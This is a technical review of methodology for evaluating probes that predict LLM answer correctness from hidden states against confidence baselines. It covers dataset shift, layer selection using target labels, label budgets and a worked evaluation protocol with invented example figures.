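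The near-zero transfer scores depend partly on how Stacey and colleagues graded the answers. When they graded with GPT-5, the leave-one-out score for the same Llama probes rose from 0.03 to 0.14. They also trained new probes on GPT-5's grades for PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. With GPT-5 as the grader, these probes scored 0.69 on familiar data, 0.31 with one dataset left out and 0.46 after training on a different task. With AlignScore as the grader, the probe trained on PubMedQA itself scored −0.08.

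A probe can't score well on two measures of correctness that disagree this much. AlignScore gave low marks to PubMedQA answers that said only yes or no, so a probe trained on its scores may partly learn the form of the answer. One of the researchers compared 50 pairs of news summaries, and GPT-5 agreed with those preferences somewhat better than AlignScore did (0.52 against 0.32, where 0 is chance), but the intervals overlapped widely. The failure on long answers is therefore less certain than the failure on short ones, where the overall pattern was similar across graders.

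### Small differences that grow

Choices that hardly affect the score on familiar data can matter a great deal after a shift. The following PRRs are averages over Llama and Gemma on two short-answer datasets and PubMedQA:

| Readout | Same dataset | One dataset left out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average of response tokens | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Last layer, average of response tokens | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
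| Middle layer, last response token | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Middle layer, random response token | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Using the last token instead of the average lowers the score by 0.01 on familiar data and by 0.16 on a different task. Leave-one-out testing would not have revealed this drop, because the last token did slightly better than the average in that test. A random token did much worse than the last token on familiar data but better on a different task. Across six models, averaging scored 0.20 on a different task, while the last token scored 0.08.

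The gap between layers is probably somewhat smaller than the table shows. On one of the short-answer datasets, Llama's last-layer probe scored −0.33 on a different task with the main seed, but averaged −0.02 over five seeds. Using that average would raise the last layer's score from −0.05 to about zero. Using the five-seed average for Llama's middle layer would lower the middle layer's score from 0.25 to about 0.21. The gap would then be about 0.21 instead of 0.30, still far larger than the 0.06 on familiar data.

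Validation on familiar data can still pick a layer that transfers well. Stacey and colleagues report scores for eight or more layers in each of six models. In every model, the layer that scored best on familiar data was at most 0.03 below the best layer when one dataset was left out, and at most 0.09 below it on a different task. But validation greatly understated how much the choice of layer mattered. Someone who saw a difference of 0.06 and kept the last layer for convenience would have lost nearly all of the signal on a different task.

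The way a probe is trained can have a similar effect. A linear probe on the middle layer scored 0.52 on familiar data and 0.26 on a different task when trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps. The same probe scored 0.39 and 0.05 when its weights were computed exactly with a formula. Changing the number of layers in the neural-network probe had little effect on transfer.

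### Choosing the layer with labels from the target

Suppose a researcher trains a probe at every layer on dataset A, tests all of them on dataset B and reports the best score as "transfer from A to B". The researcher has used B's labels to choose the layer, though not to train the probes. The reported score is too high partly because the best of many noisy scores benefits from luck, and partly because the researcher used information about which layer works well on B that someone with labels only from A wouldn't have. Testing the chosen probe on a fresh sample from B would remove only the effect of luck.

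*Knowing When Not to Answer* tested how probes transfer between four datasets under two ways of choosing the layer. The researchers first used, for each model, the layer with the best average score when the probe was trained and tested on the same dataset. This method does not use transfer scores, but it does use labels from all four datasets, including the targets. They had set the criterion for failure in advance: an average AUROC between datasets of 0.65 or lower, or at least 0.20 below the average within datasets. Transfer failed for four of the six models. When the researchers chose each layer from the training dataset alone, it failed for all six. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the average transfer AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.72.

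Transfer results can also depend on which datasets are included. Adding two more datasets moved the common layer in three of the six models. The lowest transfer score between the math problems and one set of questions about passages then fell from 0.66 to 0.38, while the highest stayed at 0.94. The study also reports some results at the best layer for each target, but labels them as upper bounds. That is a reasonable way to use such scores, because a probe that transfers poorly at its best layer will not do better at a layer chosen without using the target's scores.

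In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, the shift is in writing style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, as textbook prose, patient questions, clinical notes and casual internet posts. The probes trained on the textbook versions of 400 questions and were tested on all four versions of the other 100. The size of the drop from textbook prose to the other styles depended on how the researchers chose the layer:

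| Rule for choosing the layer | Labels it uses | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each style | Every style | 0.095 |
| One layer with the best average over the styles | Every style | 0.080 |
| Best layer for textbook prose | Textbook only | 0.160 |

Only the last rule fits someone who has labelled textbook questions and expects questions from patients. The first rule picks the highest score for every style, so no other rule can beat it on any of them. The second rule has a smaller drop, 0.080, because it also gives up some accuracy on textbook prose.

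The textbook AUROC averaged 0.775. The first and third rules both pick the best textbook layer. If the textbook AUROC was the same under both, the other styles averaged about 0.68 when the layer was chosen with the target's labels and 0.615 when it was chosen without them. By the formula for selection optimism, luck could explain from a third to all of that difference, depending on how strongly the layers' errors correlate.

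### A validation set that picked layers 4 and 5

Choosing the layer only on the training dataset avoids this inflation, but it can fail in another way. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes meant to detect when a model says something it knows is false. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. For each probe from earlier work, they chose the earliest layer that reached the highest AUROC on held-out examples from the probe's training dataset.

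This rule gave a layer near the middle of the network for most probes, but layers 4 and 5 for two of them. One of the two was trained on true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. The other came from yes and no answers to a single question, "Are you being deceptive?" The examples for each probe differ in an obvious word, so even a very early layer can probably separate them perfectly, and the rule then picks the earliest layer that does.

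The researchers replaced these with layers 22 and 36, which did best on a separate role-play dataset. The AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones were:

| Probe | Layer | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Truth against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty instruction | 4 | 0.645 | 0.472 | 0.520 |
| Honesty instruction | 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
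| One question | 5 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.505 |
| One question | 36 | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |

In the first test, true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones followed the character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. The second test removes that clue. In the last test, the model has to put its answer to a sum such as 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is right but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

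The early layers were near chance on most tests, but the later layers were not reliably better. Layer 22 did much better when the prompt revealed the answer and slightly worse when it didn't. Its score of 0.170 on the last test means it usually ranked the wrong answer that followed the instructions above the correct one. The layer chosen using labels from a third dataset had a stronger signal, but much of that signal was about following instructions.

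Changing the training data worked better. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts, including cases where the prompt told the model to give the wrong answer. They used the same rule on held-out training data to choose the probe's layer, and got layer 20. The probe scored 0.980 and 0.976 on the two character tests. Its perfect score on the bracket test is weaker evidence, because they designed the training data with that kind of problem in mind. The ordinary validation rule worked here once the training examples no longer contained a shortcut.

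### A ranking can transfer when a threshold does not

A system that withholds doubtful answers needs a threshold as well as a ranking. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a model declined to answer when a probe trained on other datasets gave a probability above 0.5 that the question was unanswerable. The researchers had calibrated that probability on held-out data from the training datasets. Under this rule, the two models they examined closely declined 94% to 99% of the math problems and none of the questions in one passage dataset. Yet within single datasets, the probe ranked questions better than chance in seven of eight cases.

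A prompt telling the model to abstain from unanswerable questions did better than the probe in all four models tested, by 0.05 to 0.09 in the share of questions handled correctly. The prompt used no labels and had no threshold to transfer. The best threshold was also unstable in the medical study, where for one model it ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 when the same questions were written in different styles.

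### When transfer works

In the medical study, training the probe on about half of the specialties and testing it on the others lowered AUROC by only 0.03. Moving to a different exam collection lowered it more. With the layer fixed on the original data, AUROC fell by 0.12 on the medical parts of MMLU, a general knowledge test, and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions.

The style of the questions doesn't seem to explain the larger drop. When Claude rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions to resemble the original exam but left the answers alone, the AUROC barely changed, from 0.561 to 0.559. When it rewrote the answers too, the AUROC rose to 0.727. The difference may come from how each exam's writers construct plausible wrong answers. But Claude also wrote the probe's training data, so some of the gain may come from familiar phrasing.

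The probes in *Knowing When Not to Answer* transferred well between datasets where questions were unanswerable for the same reason. Their AUROC was 0.77 to 0.97 when transferred between two sets of math problems with missing information, and 0.77 to 0.90 between two sets of questions about passages that lacked the answer. Like Orgad and colleagues' results, this suggests that transfer depends more on how similar the underlying problem is than on whether the dataset is new.

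Xi and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a probe can still beat verbalized confidence on new datasets. They trained their probe on TriviaQA, and it also beat verbalized confidence on their three other datasets. This is compatible with ProbeDrift because the baselines differ. Token probabilities were a weak signal for Xi and colleagues' reasoning models, but sequence probability was hard to beat in ProbeDrift, where the models gave short answers directly. A probe trained on another dataset could therefore be better than a model's verbalized confidence and still worse than its token probabilities.

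Baselines fitted to labels can also fail when the dataset changes. Xi and colleagues used TriviaQA labels to rescale Qwen's stated confidence. The rescaled confidence matched the probe's calibration on TriviaQA but not on the other datasets.

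## Which comparison is fair for which claim?

In the research on probe robustness that Stacey and colleagues surveyed, 61% of papers left out strong baselines trained on labels, and 46% left out strong ones that need no labels. How much this matters depends on what the paper concludes. Researchers use a probe's score to argue that hidden states contain information about correctness, that a model contains more of this information than it can express, or that a system should use a probe. A weak baseline doesn't undermine the first claim, but it can badly distort the other two.

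### Do hidden states contain information about correctness?

The claim that a probe performs better than chance doesn't depend on how well the model states its confidence. Researchers can search every layer and token position for the best probe, as long as they don't use the test questions to choose it. If the chosen probe has an AUROC of 0.80 on new questions, that result supports the claim equally well whether verbalized confidence has an AUROC of 0.60 or 0.79.

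Controls matter much more because a hidden state also encodes the words of the question, and those words alone may be enough to predict the label. Kazei trained a probe to tell whether a question concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff, and it reached 98.2% accuracy. Classifiers that used only text features reached 94% to 95%, because the year in the question nearly determines the answer. The hidden state does contain this information, but the probe's accuracy is weak evidence about what the model itself inferred.

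A classifier fitted to the text with the same labels helps to show how much of a probe's performance depends on access to the model's internal states. In the logic task that Villuri and colleagues used, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.759 for word overlap between the conclusion and the premises and 0.642 for a separate text-encoding model. Probes on the first few layers never exceeded 0.60, which also suggests that the signal comes from later processing.

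Without a control, a score can look better than it is. Mishra and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.750 on areas of physics absent from its training data, but runs with shuffled labels reached similar scores often enough (p = 0.368) that the result doesn't establish transfer to new areas.

### Does the model know more than it can express?

Gekhman and colleagues give this claim an exact form, which they call Definition 2. Let K be the share of right–wrong answer pairs that a score orders correctly, averaged over the facts in a dataset. A probe is evidence of hidden knowledge if

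K(probe) > max K(S) + Δ

where the maximum runs over all external scores S, meaning all those that use only the model's token probabilities. The margin Δ guards against chance differences, and they set it with a paired significance test at the 5% level.

Weak baselines are a serious problem because the definition uses the maximum over external scores. Suppose the probe scores 0.80 and three external scores reach 0.62, 0.66 and 0.70. The probe's lead appears to be 0.10. If someone then finds a prompt that scores 0.77, the lead drops to 0.03, although the model and the probe have not changed. Trying another external score can raise the maximum but never lower it. Apart from noise, the lead over the baselines tried so far is therefore at least as large as the lead under the definition.

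Researchers can't try every prompt, so they can only approximate the maximum external score. Gekhman and colleagues also point out that one good internal score is enough to show that hidden knowledge exists, and that a better probe might reveal more. Both points are fair, but they support a narrower conclusion, such as "the probe ranked answers better than P(True) and two answer probabilities did", which lets readers judge how thorough the search for external scores was.

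That search can include scores trained on labels, because the definition allows fitted parameters as long as nobody fitted them on the tested facts. A classifier that combines P(True) with the answer probabilities would therefore count as external, but none of the three external scores in the study was fitted. The researchers also didn't optimize the prompt that asked for answers, and they acknowledge that a carefully written one might do much better. They saw little variation among the versions that reliably produced the right kind of answer. Still, Kim and Kang's results show that an answer's probability can depend strongly on the text before it.

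Choosing the best external score by its test result somewhat inflates the baselines' performance. This is a cautious choice when testing for hidden knowledge, because it makes hidden knowledge harder to demonstrate. It would be unfair when comparing methods to decide which to deploy.

A small lead for the probe is also weaker evidence than it seems. Villuri and colleagues note that when a model must answer YES or NO, its final hidden state determines the margin between the two words, and the margin determines the answer. Each step can lose information but can't add any. With unlimited labels, a flexible enough classifier trained on the final hidden state would therefore predict correctness at least as well as the margin does. This guarantee doesn't cover a different prompt, which produces different hidden states.

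They use the same chain to diagnose a model whose answers are no better than chance. If the margin ranks well, the model's threshold is wrong, and fitting a new one should fix the problem. If the probe ranks well but the margin doesn't, the probe has found information missing from the output. If both rank poorly, the probe hasn't found any such information.

The result also depends on what counts as "expressing" knowledge. For 9% of questions, Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 samples. This is good evidence of a gap between what the model can recognize and what it generates, and it doesn't depend on the wording of a confidence question. A gap between a probe and a one-word verdict may be less meaningful. When Villuri and colleagues let their smallest model reason for up to 2,048 tokens,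 its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%, so the model could express the verdict when it used much more computation.

Fine-tuning is harder to classify. Xi and colleagues trained a model to state the probe's scores as its own confidence. For Qwen, this lowered ECE from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on average over three other datasets. But they started from the base version of the model and changed its weights, so their result shows that a closely related model can learn to report this confidence, but doesn't show whether the original could have reported it if asked properly.

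### "Users see the untuned score"

A common defence of the usual comparison between tuned probes and untuned scores is that people who ask a chatbot how sure it is get a raw number, without rescaling or a search over prompts. The untuned score is then the right baseline for judging how far users can trust that number, or whether a probe would improve on it.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) makes this comparison for a model that forecasts news events. The model's stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe at layer 21. This miscalibration matters to anyone relying on the stated probabilities, because the model was right only 70% of the time when it stated 0.93 and only 44% of the time when it stated 0.75.

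The comparison doesn't show that a probe is the best remedy, because a developer could instead use the probe's training labels to rescale the stated probabilities, turning 0.93 into 0.70 and 0.75 into 0.44. Rescaling wouldn't be enough on one outside news source, where the stated probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.587.

The defence also depends on testing what users see. Ghosh and colleagues note that most benchmarks of verbal confidence use a single prompt template. If the researchers wrote that template and no product uses it, the result applies to one untuned prompt rather than to users' experience.

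### Should a system use a probe?

A comparison meant to help someone choose a method should give every method the same labels and report how much compute each one needs to run. Perez and colleagues proposed, for prompts, that labels used for selection count toward the label budget. By that rule, a probe fitted on 1,200 answers and chosen on 400 has a budget of 1,600, and the verbal and sampling methods should get 1,600 too.

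*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) follows this rule closely. Every method that learns from labels uses the same questions and the same five folds, which keep linked questions together. The candidates progress from the model's raw probability for its chosen option to several ways of rescaling it, and then to classifiers that use 24 features of the option scores. The last classifier also receives the middle and final hidden states.

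The study's own method also uses unlabelled questions. With hidden states included, it had a better Brier score in five of eight model-dataset combinations than the best predictor based on the single probability, but the difference was too uncertain in all eight to tell which was better.

The running costs differ as much as the label budgets:

| Score | Extra work per answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
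| Probe | One weighted sum | Hidden states |
| Token-probability score | Almost none | Token probabilities |
| Verbalized confidence | A short reply, or a long one with reasoning | Text |
| P(True) | One more pass over the question and answer | Token probabilities |
| Agreement among ten samples | About ten more answers | Text |

In the table, probes seem to need almost no extra resources, but this applies only to someone who runs the model. Xi and colleagues point out that interfaces that return only text don't provide hidden states. In *Mycelium*, a review of methods for detecting wrong answers, Belikova and Rykov (2026) add that detectors based on a model's internals are often tied to one architecture, layer or checkpoint. Updating the model may mean fitting the probe again, possibly with new labels. Some detectors can instead run the text through a second, open model, but a paper should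 report this as a different method because the signal no longer comes from the model that wrote the answer.

Probes can need extra computation too. Mishra and colleagues' main result, an AUROC of 0.760, comes from averaging hidden states over four versions of each problem. A separately tuned probe that used a single version reached 0.747. A system that uses only one version should score closer to 0.747, and it would need four passes to match 0.760.

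The choice of baseline matters as much as its budget. Mishra and colleagues' probe beat a probe on the input embeddings by 0.19, but beat the fitted entropy score by only 0.03. The larger lead helps show that the signal isn't just in the wording. The smaller lead matters to someone deciding whether to set up access to hidden states, because the entropy score is an easier alternative. Mishra and colleagues recommend this kind of fitted, paired comparison as the default.

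### Why equal numbers of trials are not equal opportunity

*Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* recommends giving baselines the same attention as a heavily tuned new method. The 2025 guidelines don't define "the same", and trying 160 prompts because the probe had 160 readouts wouldn't establish that both methods received equal attention.

One reason is that each trial of a probe fits thousands of weights to labels, whereas trying a new prompt involves no fitting. Another is compute, because a single pass over the questions can save the hidden states for all 160 readouts, but every new prompt needs its own pass and every new sampling temperature needs new answers.

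Searching over readouts and searching over prompts may also differ in how much they can improve AUROC. If the true AUROCs of 160 readouts have a standard deviation of 0.005, a perfect search would improve on the average readout by about 0.014, using the same S(K) as in the formula for selection optimism. If the true AUROCs of 20 prompts have a standard deviation of 0.03, a perfect search would gain about 0.059. The readout search would then gain about a quarter as much from eight times as many trials. Searching over readouts can instead gain more if they include some very good token positions and the prompts are all close paraphrases.

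Copying settings from one method to another doesn't solve the problem either. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) studied optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Earlier papers had reported that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. When all the optimizers were carefully tuned, the advantage fell to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. The best settings for one optimizer could be poor for another, so comparing them with shared settings was unfair. Similarly, knowing a good temperature for sampling confidence doesn't help us find the best wording for P(True).

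Methods with the same time limit can use different amounts of computing time. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) audited their own AutoML tool, which automatically searches for a good model for a table of data. It had beaten two established tools on 59.4% of 143 datasets, but it chose its models by test score, and its median run took 120 seconds under a nominal limit of 60. After they corrected both faults, it won on 34.3% of the datasets, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of either established tool.

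On 104 of the datasets, they could isolate the effect of choosing on the test set, and it accounted for only 4.8 percentage points of the drop. They attribute most of the rest to computing time. Similarly, in large probe comparisons, giving the two sides unequal resources may matter more than a lucky choice of layer.

A better way to compare searches is to show how the best score grows with the number of trials. *Show Your Work* (2019) recommends plotting the expected best validation score against the tuning budget. Its reanalysis of earlier results found a case in which the baselines' budget was too small. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), Tang, Lee and colleagues proved that the original estimator of this curve is biased and tends to underestimate it, and they derived an unbiased alternative.

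Allowing the same prompt to be drawn twice underestimates the best score expected from a given number of different prompts. Suppose four prompts have validation AUROCs of 0.66, 0.68, 0.70 and 0.74. Across the six possible pairs of different prompts, the better score averages 0.717. If repeats are allowed, the average falls to 0.711, because drawing a prompt again adds no new chance of a good score. If the curve of expected best score against number of prompts has levelled off by 20 prompts, more prompts of the same kind would probably not help. If it is still rising, the verbal baseline has not yet reached its best performance.

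### A worked protocol

Suppose a team has 2,000 labelled questions and one answer to each from a 32-layer model, and half the answers are correct. The team wants to know whether to use a probe, and decides in advance that a lead below 0.03 AUROC wouldn't justify the trouble.

1. Split the data by question into 1,200 for fitting, 400 for validation and 400 for testing. Every method may use the first 1,600 labels as it likes, and none may use the test labels.
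2. Save the hidden states at every layer and five token positions. Fit 160 probes on the 1,200 questions, and keep the one with the best validation AUROC.
3. Write 20 confidence prompts that differ in scale, format and worked examples. These prompts fit no weights, so the team can rank them on all 1,600 questions, which takes 32,000 short replies.
4. Draw ten answers per question at each of three temperatures, or 48,000 answers. Comparing two, five and ten samples under two matching rules gives 18 settings without further sampling.
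5. Fit a logistic regression that combines the best stated confidence, the best agreement score and the answer's token probability.
6. Fit the same kind of rescaling, such as Platt scaling, to every score on the validation questions.
7. Write down all the settings, then score the test questions once.
8. Apply the same settings to a second dataset whose labels nobody has used for any choice.

Nested cross-validation could replace the fixed split when there are fewer labels. All methods must also score the same answer at the same point in the text.

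The team also has to decide what to do when a model fails to state a usable number. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) ranks its confidence prompts partly by how often this happens and replaces each missing value with the average of the model's stated confidences across the whole test set. This slightly favours the baseline, since a deployed system receives questions one at a time. Using the average from the validation set would avoid this.

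The invented AUROCs, with the probe's lead and its 95% interval on the first dataset, are:

| Score | First dataset | Probe's lead | Second dataset | Extra answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one fixed prompt | 0.70 | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.17) | 0.69 | 0 |
| Stated confidence, best of 20 prompts | 0.74 | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.13) | 0.73 | 0 |
| Agreement, best of 18 settings | 0.75 | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.74 | 10 |
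| Fitted combination | 0.79 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.76 | 10 |
| Probe, best of 160 readouts | 0.82 | – | 0.74 | 0 |

The intervals come from a paired bootstrap. The team draws 400 test questions at random with replacement, computes both methods' AUROCs on the same draw and subtracts one from the other. It repeats this 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. A draw with unusually hard cases tends to lower both AUROCs, and the subtraction cancels this shared effect. If a dataset has several answers to each question, the team should draw whole questions rather than individual answers.

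With an AUROC near 0.80, each method's score has a standard error of about 0.022. If the two methods' errors correlate at 0.5, their difference also has a standard error of about 0.022, so the interval extends about 0.04 to either side and the test set is too small to confirm a lead of 0.03. Narrowing the interval to 0.03 on either side would take about 840 questions. The team should do this calculation before splitting the data. The bootstrap also omits random variation from fitting and choosing, which can only be measured by repeating the procedure on new splits.

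These results support the claim that hidden states contain information about correctness, if the probe also passes the controls. They don't establish that the model knows more than it can express, because the probe's lead over the best external score might be zero. On the first dataset, the probe does about as well as the combination without generating ten extra answers, which gives a team that runs its own model and expects similar questions a good reason to choose it. On questions like those in the second dataset, the probe is almost no better than the best prompt.

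The second dataset can play this role only if researchers don't use it to make any choices. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) describes three ways to choose a model that must work on new kinds of data. Researchers can validate on held-out examples from the training datasets, on each training dataset in turn while training on the others, or on labeled examples from the target dataset. The paper rejects the last option as a valid benchmark, and it limits each algorithm to 20 attempts when reporting such results.

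Tuning a probe without target labels doesn't guarantee a good choice of settings, as *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) emphasizes. A team with several labelled datasets can hold out each one in turn for validation, which better approximates using the probe on a new dataset. The final test still needs a separate dataset that wasn't used for tuning.

### Performance against label budget

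A comparison at 1,600 labels doesn't help someone who has 100. The team could repeat the procedure with smaller random subsets of its labels, always scoring the same test questions, and average over several subsets of each size. Continuing the invented example, the test AUROCs might be:

| Labels for fitting and choosing | Stated confidence | Combination | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.73 (equal weights) | – |
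| 100 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 1,600 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

This table would be more useful than naming a single winner. It shows that the probe needs between 400 and 1,600 labels to overtake the combination, and that with 100 it does worse than a fixed prompt. With so few labels, the probe should also be tested in its most favorable setup, such as with the layer and token fixed in advance so that all 100 labels go into fitting. The crossover points may be quite different for another model or dataset, which is a reason to publish the whole curve.

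### What a paper should report

Belikova and Rykov ask for three things alongside a detector's score: where its labels came from, how the researchers calibrated it, and how they combined smaller predictions into one. Comparisons between probes and confidence scores need somewhat more:

- The claim, and the smallest lead that would support it, both fixed before the test.
- The number of labels each method used for fitting, choosing and rescaling, and any earlier work on the same dataset that guided its settings.
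- Every readout, prompt and sampling setting tried, with scores for the ones dropped.
- The exact rule for finding the token, the full text of the prompts, and the rule for matching sampled answers.
- How many times anyone used test labels to make a decision, which should be zero.
- The number of questions left out, and how the researchers handled missing confidence scores.
- AUROC, and both ECE and Brier scores before and after the same rescaling.
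- A paired interval for each difference, and whether it resamples answers, questions or larger groups.
- The access each method needs, and its measured cost per answer, including extra samples and reasoning.
- Results on a dataset that played no part in any choice, and performance at several label budgets.

Most of these items require only record-keeping. The prompt search and the label-budget curve take significant computing time, but a paper can reasonably leave them out if it claims only that hidden states contain information about correctness.
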